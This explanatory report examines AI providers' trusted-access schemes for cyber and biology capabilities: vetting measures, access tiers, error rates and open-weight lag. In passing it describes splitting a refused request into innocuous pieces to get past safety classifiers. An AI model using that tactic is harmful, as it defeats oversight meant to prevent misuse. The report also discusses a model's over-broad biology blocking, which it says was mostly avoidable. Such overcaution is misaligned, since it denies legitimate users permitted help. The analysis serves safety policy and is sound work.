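# Granting dangerous AI capabilities on the basis of predicted user trustworthiness

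## What trusted-access schemes are and how their errors are counted

In a trusted-access scheme, an AI provider (the company that runs a model and decides who may use it) unlocks restricted capabilities for users it has vetted. These capabilities, at present mainly in cybersecurity and biology, could do serious damage if misused. The public gets the model with strict safeguards, while applicants who satisfy the provider about who they are and what they do get a version that refuses fewer requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run such schemes.

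Trusted-access schemes exist because the same request can come from a legitimate user or a criminal. For example, someone might ask a model for a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a flaw that is already publicly known. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems before criminals do, routinely need such exploits to check whether a repair holds. An intruder could make the same request in preparation for a crime.

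*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example in which a user requests an exploit for a critical flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. Under default safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer substitutes, such as a scanner that checks for vulnerable versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit, a vulnerable server to test it on and a set of notes. When the next prompt asked for an attack on a live target, the model declined even for that user. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant with stricter access requirements, complied and broke into a test machine. OpenAI said it had trained this variant mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a large gain in skill, so the vetting determined which of the model's existing abilities a user could access.

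### Why the wording of a request cannot settle the matter

A capability such as finding software flaws is dual-use, meaning it can be used to protect or to harm. The usual safeguard is a safety classifier, a program that scans requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Some classifiers reroute requests instead of blocking them. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page describes automated monitors that send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

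If a security tester and an intruder send the same request for an exploit, a classifier that has only the text must treat them the same way. Blocking the request denies the tester a legitimate tool, and allowing it gives the intruder the exploit. Better training can improve the classifier's decisions when legitimate and malicious requests are worded differently, as many are, but it cannot distinguish between these two users.

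*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the problem with a biology question: which features of viral surface proteins do human antibodies recognise? A vaccine researcher may need the answer, but so may someone who wants to alter a virus to evade the immune system. Wybitul calls refusing the researcher over-refusal and helping the attacker under-refusal. Under-refusal does more damage than one harmless-looking answer suggests, because an attacker can break a plainly harmful question that the model would refuse into a series of mundane ones that it answers. The rest of the conversation offers little protection, because a dishonest user can invent an employer or a purpose.

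A provider could remove the capability from the model altogether, but then testers and vaccine researchers would lose it too. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls this all-or-nothing choice the dual-use dilemma, a term it traces to Miller and Selgelid (2007). The paper treats training a separate model for each class of user as the gold standard. Because that is too expensive for the largest systems, it proposes a cheaper method that approximates those models in one training run. Even with perfect separate models, the provider would still have to decide which users should get which model.

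Wybitul proposes using information about the user in addition to analyzing the text. The provider sorts sensitive knowledge into categories and sets a check for each, perhaps an identity document for moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. Software then classifies each answer as the model produces it, looks up whether the user has passed the relevant check, and either releases the answer or prompts the user for the missing credential.

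The argument for trusted access is strongest where the model would otherwise refuse. Honest users can still accept the refusal, or they can go through the check and get their answer, so none of them is worse off. The scheme also remains safe if the checks keep out nearly all adversaries, an assumption Wybitul does not test.

Reducing under-refusal is more burdensome, because the provider has to put checks in front of knowledge that people now get freely. Wybitul estimated that a crude rule covering every pathogen-related query would burden only 0.85% of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5% that one existing classifier system refuses by mistake. An equally crude rule for code would burden many more queries, because programming makes up a far larger share of what people ask models to do.

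### How providers came to vet users

Other industries vetted customers long before AI companies did. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites the know-your-customer (KYC) checks that banks use to verify a customer's identity and standing before serving them. It also cites US guidance that asks gene-synthesis companies to verify that a buyer is a legitimate member of the scientific community. OpenAI took a cruder approach in 2020, when it kept its model behind an online interface and admitted a small group of users. The paper notes that this approach also withholds harmless capabilities.

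Their paper appeared in April 2025 and Wybitul's in May. In June *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposed a second purpose for the idea. It argued that developers had been asking only how attackers might abuse a capability, and that they should also use access to give defenders an advantage. One of its model schemes would let many security researchers generate exploits under monitoring. OpenAI developed a scheme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is for selected institutions. It refers to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report from that July, so the programme probably took shape in the following months.

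OpenAI launched its first cybersecurity scheme in February 2026. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company argued that "find vulnerabilities in my code" could be the start of a repair or of an attack, and that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered people working in good faith. By April it was extending the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described the change as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. Anthropic was far more selective at the time, giving about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

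The two companies' schemes have since become more alike. By June, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access, Anthropic had admitted more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three access levels, each with its own entry conditions and unlocked capabilities. OpenAI opened its specialised biology model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. It initially released its newest cybersecurity model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers, as Shao reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (2026).

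### Three judgements about a user

"Vetting" covers three judgements. Verifying identity establishes that applicants are who they claim to be. Verifying authorisation establishes that they have permission for the work, for example from the owner of the system they mean to attack. Risk prediction estimates how likely they are to cause harm once they have access. A provider can check identity and authorisation against a passport, a company register or a signed contract, but no document can confirm how an applicant will behave in the future.

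A person's identity and affiliation don't reliably show whether they will cause harm. An employee of a real testing firm, with a genuine passport and a signed contract, can copy an exploit and sell it. A hobbyist who finds flaws in free software and reports them to its maintainers may have no employer or contract and mean no harm. Identity checks have some effect on conduct, though they don't predict it. Wybitul expects them to work mainly by leaving a trail for investigators and by deterring people who know they could be traced.

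Providers and researchers tend not to separate the three. Shah and colleagues put "user identity and trustworthiness" under one heading. The checks they suggest include government-issued ID, lists of known terrorists, and a reading of the user's past queries to judge how likely that user is to undermine the safeguards. The ID check is verification, and the reading of past queries is prediction. Checking a terrorist list involves both, since it establishes whether a name is on the list now, but the provider cares because of what the person might do.

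*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, April 2026) further blurs the distinction between verification and prediction. OpenAI wanted systems that can "validate trustworthy users and use cases", with access grounded in "verification, trust signals, and accountability". But trustworthiness is partly a claim about the future, so the word "validate" makes a forecast sound as certain as a passport check. A month later, OpenAI wrote more precisely that before widening access it needed to be surer of the user's identity, the systems under test and the permission to test them, which are all matters for verification.

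The same mixture appears in entry requirements. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant must prove their identity with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house attack team applying for a higher access level must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and its organisation must attest that it carries out background checks. The background checks come closest to prediction, because a person's record matters here mainly as a sign of what they may do next. Anthropic relies on the employer to make that judgement.

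The remedy for a scheme's error depends on which judgement failed. Better document checks will catch a forged passport, but they won't stop a real tester who turns to crime, because that tester's documents were all valid.

### The four outcomes of a decision

However a scheme judges applicants, it approves or refuses each one, and each either would or would not misuse access, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many applicants fall under each outcome in an invented batch of 100, 10 of whom would misuse access. The number 10 keeps the counting simple; the true share is unknown and probably far lower.

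| | Would misuse access | Would not misuse access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 8 (correct refusals) | 18 (wrongful refusals) | 26 |
| Not flagged and approved | 2 (wrongful grants) | 72 (correct grants) | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Flagging an applicant means judging them too risky. A wrongful refusal, or false positive, turns away someone who would have done no harm. A wrongful grant, or false negative, gives access to someone who goes on to misuse it. Both are distinct from mistakes in verification and can happen when every check is accurate. Admitting the corrupt tester with genuine papers is a wrongful grant, even though the papers were correctly verified. Rejecting a harmless hobbyist for having no employer is a wrongful refusal, even if the scheme is right that they have none.

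Three of the standard measures come from the bottom line and the columns. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would misuse access, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of would-be misusers the vetting flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless applicants it flags, here 18 of 90, or 20%.

Two more measures come from the rows. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who would cause harm, here 8 of 26, or about 31%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who would not cause harm, here 72 of 74, or about 97%.

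Readers often mistake sensitivity for PPV, assuming that if a process catches 80% of would-be misusers, a refused applicant is 80% likely to be dangerous. In this table, more than two-thirds of refused applicants are harmless. NPV can also mislead, because it is high whenever misuse is uncommon. If a provider approved all 100 applicants without vetting, 90% of them would be harmless, so vetting raises the figure by only seven points.

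The last measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"), applies to tools that give each applicant a risk score. The provider refuses applicants who score above a chosen cut-off, and a different cut-off would produce a different table. The AUC measures how well the tool ranks people without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that the tool scores a random person who causes harm above a random person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

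The table gives a simple example if the only scores are "flagged" and "not flagged". Ten misusers and 90 harmless applicants make 900 pairs. The misuser has the higher score in 8 × 72 = 576 pairs, and the harmless applicant has the higher score in 2 × 18 = 36. The remaining 288 pairs are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (576 + 144) / 900, or 0.80.

A provider cannot fill in such a table from its own records. It can watch the 74 people it approved and may in time discover the two who misuse access, which gives an estimate of NPV. It learns almost nothing about the 26 it refused, because they never had access to misuse. Sensitivity, the false positive rate, PPV and AUC all depend on the missing data about those 26. A provider could collect that data by admitting some flagged applicants and seeing what they do, but this would risk serious harm when the capability is dangerous.

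The closest evidence on such forecasts comes from research on recidivism and violence, because courts, prisons and hospitals have long scored people for risk and researchers have followed many of them to see who did harm. The people studied mostly have a criminal or psychiatric history, and the outcome measured is a new arrest or an assault. AI providers instead vet professionals applying for a tool, and they fear a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The stakes also differ, since a wrong score in the existing settings can deprive someone of their liberty, while wrongly granting AI access could injure a great many strangers.

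## Choosing which capabilities to restrict and how many access levels to offer

Before judging applicants, a provider has to decide which capabilities should require an application. Restricting too few lets attackers get dangerous help without any check, while restricting too many makes harmless people apply for capabilities they could safely have been given, and the vetting will wrongly refuse some of those people.

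### Weighing misuse against use

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe choosing which capabilities to restrict as a misuse-use tradeoff. Restricting a capability prevents some harmful uses and some useful ones, and the tradeoff is unfavourable when the restriction reduces use more than misuse. They consider a restriction warranted when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and a targeted intervention is possible. Their examples are predicting new toxins, creating harmful images and automating spear phishing (deceptive messages tailored to each victim).

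A provider can begin by listing what people would do with the capability. Someone with a model that finds software flaws might check their own code before releasing it, or break into a company whose software is out of date. For each harmful use, Anderljung and Hazell look at the "misuse chain", the steps a person must complete before harm occurs. A poisoner with a newly designed toxin still has to get the ingredients, make the toxin and deliver it. If suppliers can block the purchase of ingredients, restricting the design step may prevent little additional harm while depriving drug researchers of a useful tool.

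The provider then estimates how much a restriction would reduce each use and compares open release, vetted access and no release. The table below does this with invented figures. It assumes that open release would give legitimate users 100 units of benefit. Vetted access prevents 70% of the harm from misuse and preserves 80 of those units, because the provider refuses some legitimate users and others never apply. No release prevents all the harm but brings no benefit.

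| Harm under open release | Net value of open release | Net value of vetted access | Net value of no release | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 78.5 | 0 | Open release |
| 60 | 40 | 62 | 0 | Vetted access |
| 1,000 | −900 | −220 | 0 | No release |

With these figures, vetted access is the best option when the harm under open release would be between about 29 and 267 units. Below that range, the drawbacks of vetting outweigh the harm it prevents. Above it, the 30% of harm that vetting fails to prevent outweighs the whole benefit. If vetting prevented 95% of the harm, vetted access would remain worthwhile up to 1,600 units. So the more damage a capability could do, the more reliable vetting has to be to justify giving anyone access.

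An estimate of the harm from offering a capability should count only harm that misusers could not have caused with other tools. A criminal who can already buy a working exploit gains little from a model that writes the same one. The estimate is hardest to make for the most dangerous capabilities, because a rare catastrophe can account for most of the total and there are few past cases from which to judge its probability.

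### Giving defenders an advantage

The table treats all legitimate use as equally valuable. *Asymmetry by Design*, the 2025 paper that proposed using access to help defenders, gives a reason to value defensive use more highly. Defensive use reduces future misuse when defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. Once a hospital's software supplier has repaired a flaw, for example, an attacker who later obtains an equally capable model cannot exploit it in systems that have the repair.

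The paper calls its strategy differential access and describes three approaches of increasing strictness. With Promote Access, the developer makes lower-risk capabilities widely available and encourages defenders to adopt them. With Manage Access, it controls who can use riskier capabilities. With Deny by Default, it withholds the most dangerous ones from almost everyone. Even then, the paper recommends that developers give defenders priority, so that they can prepare for adversaries who will gain similar capabilities.

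When OpenAI reviews applications to its cybersecurity scheme, it considers identity, risk and intended use, and also the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. If two equally honest researchers applied, and one maintained software that millions of people use while the other studied an obscure program, OpenAI could prefer the maintainer without thinking the other researcher more dangerous, so a refusal from such a scheme is not always a prediction of misuse.

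In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a framework that sorts biological AI tools into risk tiers. Rating a whole tool makes sense when it does one job, such as designing proteins. A general model like Claude or GPT can help with both school homework and virology, so its provider also has to draw boundaries between kinds of request.

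### From Project Glasswing to three access levels

Anthropic began near the strict end. In early April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its Mythos Preview model to search their own software for flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the project started with roughly 50 partners and in June added about 150 more in over 15 countries. The new group included power, water and healthcare organisations and many vendors whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It chose partners largely by how much harm their defensive work could prevent, as differential access recommends.

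The project was meant to give these organisations time to repair their software so that it would be harder to attack. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

Within about two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In October the blogger claudenews (2026) reported in *Anthropic is drawing a brighter line around “legit” cyber use* that partners had 129,000 verified findings and Anthropic's own scanning had 5,500, but cautioned that a verified flaw is not necessarily fixed. When Anthropic (2026) launched a successor effort, the Cyber Mission, that month, it wrote that Glasswing's partners had uncovered many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Finding flaws was easy by then. The company had already noted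 in June that the bottleneck was verifying them, telling the people responsible and getting repairs made. These counts don't measure how many attacks the project prevented, because nobody knows which of the flaws attackers would have found and used.

Anthropic ran a second scheme alongside Glasswing, the Cyber Verification Program, which originally had one access level and covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. Anthropic distinguished prohibited uses from high-risk dual-use work, which approved professionals could do with fewer interruptions. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company merged the two schemes in October into one with three access levels. All three now include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

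| Access level | Work it unlocks | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, building ways to detect intruders, confirming and ranking flaws | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks, writing exploits and other attack tools | Testing firms and in-house attack teams; no individuals |
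| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the highest-severity techniques | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers; no individuals |

People outside the scheme can still use the public models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts, but those models block most other cybersecurity work. Some activities are off limits at every level: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. The ban on stated intent will stop only people who disclose their plans. A company that runs a power grid does not qualify for Specialized Access on that basis alone, because most of its security work is defensive and Defense Access covers that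 work.

The merger also moved Anthropic further from restricting particular models and towards restricting capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the public version, as the same underlying model with different safeguards. It also reports that Opus 5.5, a generally available model, scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws when its safeguards were off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. If Anthropic had protected only the models it called Mythos, it would soon have left equal or greater ability unprotected in its other models.

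### Sharing results without sharing the capability

Some defenders need the flaws in their code found and fixed but don't need to direct the model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that Mythos 5 was available in Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. Claude Security now uses Mythos 5.2. In October Anthropic added OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. The Cyber Verification Program lets approved companies build defensive products on Claude, but only if their customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products whose customers can prompt the model.

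With such a product, a customer gets a report or a patch but cannot ask for an exploit. This may preserve more legitimate use than strictly limiting who can use the model, because the provider can serve people it knows little about. Some risk remains, because someone who scans another organisation's code may learn where the flaws are, and a skilled attacker can then write the exploit without the model. The provider therefore still has to check that customers control the code they submit, at least when the code is not public.

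### OpenAI's levels for cybersecurity

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also had three levels when OpenAI described it in June 2026. Ordinary users of GPT-5.5 could review code, write patches and plan defences. Vetted users could also confirm and rank flaws, analyse malicious software and test whether patches worked. The third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, required stronger verification and was for penetration testing, exploit development, simulated attacks and threat hunting (searching for intruders who may already be inside a network). A commercial contract did not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI has since released that model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber.

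According to OpenAI, the middle level could handle the vast majority of legitimate defensive work. If so, tight restrictions on the most permissive model can limit misuse without hindering most defenders much. But OpenAI did not give a figure, and its claim covers only defensive work. Penetration testers gain less from the middle level because their job is to carry out authorised attacks.

The boundaries between OpenAI's levels were not entirely clear. The company listed malware analysis as a use for the middle level, but also among the riskier tasks for which specialised access becomes relevant. It reserved exploit development for GPT-5.5-Cyber, although in its demonstration a month earlier the vetted version of GPT-5.5 had written a working exploit for the flaw in React Server Components. Writing an exploit is often the surest way to confirm that a flaw is real, so a provider that lets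 users confirm flaws will find it hard to prohibit exploits.

### One gate or several levels

A single access level is simpler than several because the provider writes one set of entry conditions and adjusts its safeguards once for everyone it approves. But the provider must then give the same capabilities to people with very different needs.

Suppose a provider approves 1,000 security professionals, of whom 900 analyse malicious software, 90 carry out penetration tests and 10 test power grids. If there is a single access level that includes every capability, all 1,000 can get help with attacking a grid, though only 10 need it. If that level includes only malware analysis, 100 people cannot get the help their jobs require. With three levels, all 1,000 can get help with malware analysis, 100 can also get help with writing exploits, and only the 10 grid testers can get help with attacking a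 grid.

The difference affects how much harm a wrongful grant can do. If one approved user in 500 would misuse access, the permissive single gate would on average give two misusers the most dangerous capability. With levels, if misusers were spread evenly among approved users, the chance that any of the 10 people at the top was a misuser would be about one in fifty. Misusers are unlikely to be spread evenly, because someone who wants to attack a grid will aim for the level that helps with grids. The gain from levels is therefore smaller than this arithmetic suggests unless the checks at the top are also stricter.

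Offering several access levels lets a provider make its checks stricter for some applicants without slowing everyone down. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has been delaying Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access, where it examines each organisation in depth with the US government. Applicants who request a higher level but qualify only for a lower one receive the lower one while the review continues. A company can also give each team only the level it needs, so its developers do not automatically get the same access as its penetration testers.

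The case against adding levels is that software has to enforce each boundary. With a single boundary, a safety classifier must separate permitted requests from prohibited ones. With three levels, it must also distinguish malware analysis from exploit writing, and an ordinary penetration test from an attack on a power grid. Anthropic warns approved users that work their level allows may still be refused or blocked. A user can also split a task into parts that each look suitable for a lower level, much as an attacker can break a harmful question into mundane ones.

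claudenews supports the three-way split, arguing that a malware analyst, a contracted tester and a team testing a flight system should not face the same limits. The post also points out a cost, which is that the company becomes the arbiter of what counts as responsible security research. More levels mean more such rulings. A further level is worth adding when it separates groups whose needs clearly differ and when a classifier can recognise the difference from the requests themselves. Cybersecurity fits fairly well, because defence, authorised attack and attacks on infrastructure correspond to different jobs in the profession.

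### Why biology has stricter limits

The boundaries are harder to draw in biology. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. These examples come from Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which explains why the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's assessments indicated that it could significantly help someone develop a weapon.

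When a safety classifier detected a biology query, it sent the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic knew this would affect many harmless questions, but accepted that because misuse could be catastrophic and because building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for all users by weeks or months. It planned to narrow the range of redirected queries later.

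In August Anthropic narrowed the classifier that sends biology requests to a weaker model. It rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the rerouting had therefore been avoidable. Users gained help with lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks without any vetting, so a better classifier could restore that use more easily than a trusted-access scheme could. The 85% figure does not show whether the new classifier misses dangerous requests more often. Anthropic reported only that it still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

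Fable 5 continued to block virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unsuitable for professional biology and drug development. Anthropic was planning an access programme for these fields with the US government, and had enrolled the first participants by August. It has since opened the Life Sciences Verification Program, where researchers can apply to use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a set of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. This small average gap can hide a much larger effect on virologists, whose whole field may be restricted.

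OpenAI also offers more than one level of access in biology. According to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations can apply to use its mainline models for work such as vaccine development, genomics and public health, provided the research fits the institution's mission. Those that need its most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI said that its older special access programme would give approved institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but that the models would still block anything associated with weaponisation. These biology routes are for organisations, whereas individuals can apply for OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme.

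Giving access only to institutions may exclude many lone attackers, but it is less effective at stopping governments. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state could apply for access through a genuine laboratory with a plausible research purpose.

It is reasonable to restrict biological capabilities more strictly than cybersecurity ones. A defender who finds a software flaw can often repair it quickly, and one patch can protect everyone who installs it. Discovering how a virus might evade immunity protects nobody until someone has developed, tested and manufactured a countermeasure, so defenders in biology gain less from getting a capability a few months early. A single misuse could also start an outbreak that spreads far beyond its target, which is why OpenAI considers it unacceptable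 to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

Two considerations weaken the contrast between biology and cybersecurity. Cyberattacks can also be enormous, as Anthropic's own estimate of 100 million people affected suggests. And biological misuse requires laboratory work and the purchase of materials, which give people outside the AI company a chance to intervene, while an attacker may be able to complete a cyberattack entirely by computer. Restricting biology also harms patients by slowing drug research. Those patients are hard to identify, and a provider that watches mainly for misuse can easily leave them out of its estimate.

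### Whether open-weight models make gates pointless

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's checks. If such a model can do what a restricted one does, a determined attacker can use it instead, and vetting burdens only people who would have followed the rules anyway. Critics can reasonably question whether a provider should vet users in that case.

Whether a capability is worth restricting depends on how far behind the open-weight models are. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated the lag in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners in April. If Epoch's lag applies to that model, open-weight models reached similar ability in October or November, and restricting Mythos Preview would now achieve little. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on a test of cyberattack scenarios,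 compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, so restricting it probably still withholds something that attackers cannot download.

Restricting a capability therefore protects against its misuse for about half a year, so the provider has to keep moving restrictions to newer capabilities. Once a capability is freely available elsewhere, restricting it prevents little misuse. The restriction also burdens legitimate users less, because a tester who is refused access can download the alternative. The provider can then open that capability to everyone and use its reviews for capabilities that are still hard to get elsewhere.

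Part of the delay's value is that it prevents attacks that would have happened in those months. The rest depends on how quickly defenders make repairs. Suppose it takes four months to verify a flaw, inform the software's maintainer, write a patch and get users to install it. If open-weight models catch up after six to seven months, only flaws that defenders find in the first two or three months will be fixed by then. Under these conditions, a provider could gain more from funding repairs than from extending the access restrictions. Anthropic launched a $35 million fund for open-source security in August.

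Who gets access during those months also matters. The June expansion brought Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Its broader three-level scheme, with Mythos models at every level, opened in October, six months after Glasswing began. By Epoch's estimate, this was about when attackers could start downloading models comparable to Mythos Preview. A small hospital that joined in October got newer and stronger models, but it had lost most of the head start the largest vendors had. This is an argument for opening a broad defensive level early, even if the upper levels stay small.

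Epoch's figure is for cybersecurity and may not hold for biology. Half a year also gives less protection in biology, because vaccines usually take longer than that to develop, test and manufacture. The case for restricting a biology capability rests mainly on the harm prevented while the capability remains scarce. A single release of a downloadable model with that capability could end the scarcity, because nobody can recall the files after people have downloaded them.

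## Checking who applicants are and what they are authorised to do

Once a provider has chosen which capabilities to restrict, it has to check applicants, mostly by verifying present facts about them. Anthropic publishes lists of the evidence it accepts for its Cyber Verification Program. Three invented applicants can show how these lists work: a researcher who works alone looking for software flaws, a testing firm with four employees, and an online retailer's in-house red team, which attacks the retailer's own systems to find weaknesses. The researcher can apply only for Defense Access, while the firm and the retailer want Red Team Access, the level for authorised attacks.

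### Identity and business registration

The applicant needs a physical government photo ID in hand and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic rejects photocopies, screenshots, digital IDs and employee badges. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the process typically takes under five minutes. The ID ties the application to a legal name, and the selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but neither is evidence that the applicant is skilled, authorised or well-intentioned.

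The firm and the retailer must identify the person applying and give the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. These details are weak evidence, since they show only that a company exists. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, note that anyone can set up a shell company, one with no real business, within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Public registers did not necessarily check owners' names, and the UK register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

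Anthropic also requires a small testing firm without industry accreditation to have been registered for at least a year, so a fraudster has to plan a year ahead or take over an older company.

### Professional standing

The researcher has to describe their security work but does not need a qualification. The testing firm can meet the evidence requirement for Red Team Access with one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident-response teams, or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. These proofs differ greatly in strength. An accreditation means an outside body has assessed the firm, while a CVE credit may only mean that someone there found one flaw.

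If the firm has no such proof, Anthropic asks for several weaker ones instead. Besides the year-old registration, the firm needs public information about its services, two testers with certifications in offensive security, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. The retailer must show that it has a serious security programme, for example through an independent audit or a bug bounty (a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws) that has run for a year. It must also name its team's leader and supply certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

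Most of this evidence shows competence, which is a questionable safeguard on its own because a skilled applicant can also do more damage. The evidence is useful partly because it takes time to acquire and other people can confirm it. Anthropic therefore prefers links to sources it can check independently, such as a certification issuer's website. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

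### Authority and intended use

The retailer has confirmed that its red team's procedure is to get approval before each test, but Anthropic cannot tell from this whether any particular test has been approved.

Permission matters even more for the testing firm, which attacks other people's systems, but Anthropic's published list for testing firms does not include the same confirmation. A contract or client reference would show that one past customer gave permission, but an accredited firm need not supply either. Approval also covers only work on the firm's own systems. To use Claude for clients, the firm must apply again, explain who operates the model and what customers receive, and name the company officer who signs off. The published requirements for this second application don't mention clients' permission for individual tests, though the contract terms may cover it.

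A provider could fill this gap by asking the firm to upload each client's authorisation, with a list of the systems it covers, before a test begins. That would delay urgent jobs and reveal the firm's clients to the provider. For the most dangerous work, the delay seems worth accepting.

A lone researcher working under a public bug bounty may have better evidence of permission than a firm does. The company running the bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws in the systems it names, and anyone can read its rules.

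In biology, OpenAI verifies that the applicant is authorised to apply on behalf of the organisation. This authorisation is different from permission to handle a particular pathogen, which a biosafety committee or regulator would have to confirm.

All three cybersecurity applicants must also explain how they will use Claude. This explanation is poor evidence of intent because anyone can invent a purpose, but it becomes more useful after approval, when the provider can compare it with what the user does. OpenAI's biology terms treat a false statement as a material breach of contract. They also require most organisations to agree to cover third-party claims that arise when their access is used in violation of the terms, which gives them a financial reason to supervise their staff.

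| Evidence | Individual researcher | Small testing firm without accreditation | In-house red team | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo ID, possibly a selfie | Required | Required for the person applying | Required for the person applying | Identity |
| Business registration | Not applicable | Required, at least a year old | Required | Identity of the organisation |
| Certifications, test reports or similar | Not required | Two certified testers, plus a recent contract, report or reference | One form of evidence | Competence |
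| Audit, annual report or bug bounty | Not required | Not required | One required | The organisation's standing |
| Advance approval of tests | Not listed | Not listed | Team confirms it | Authorisation, on the applicant's word |
| Staff background checks | Not required | Firm attests to them | Organisation attests to them | Past conduct, an indirect sign of intent |
| Description of planned use | Required | Required | Required | Stated intent |

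Anthropic also requires security measures such as multi-factor login, which keep thieves out of an approved account but don't show what its owner intends to do.

### Letting institutions vouch for researchers

A provider that cannot judge a stranger can rely on someone who knows them. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, move gradually in this direction as the risk of a tool increases. Their framework, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets three standards for users of tools above the lowest risk level:

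- An identifiable, legitimate user has a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- A user with a reason for access also passes a firmer identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and shows a link to the scientific community, perhaps through publications.
- A user with a specific project also supplies evidence of it, such as grant documents, and the reviewer may contact a colleague who knows the plans.

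For the riskiest tools, Carter and Butchello would require a specific project before letting someone download the model. They would let someone use the same tool online with just a reason for access, because the host can monitor that use and keep its safeguards in place. Contacting a colleague is the hardest of these checks for an impostor to pass, because a second person would have to lie.

The criteria draw on customer checks at companies that make DNA to order. Carter and Butchello note that those companies often also ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer when an order resembles a pathogen or toxin. They acknowledge that common measures of legitimacy favour well-resourced institutions, and that decisions ultimately depend on the reviewer's good-faith judgement.

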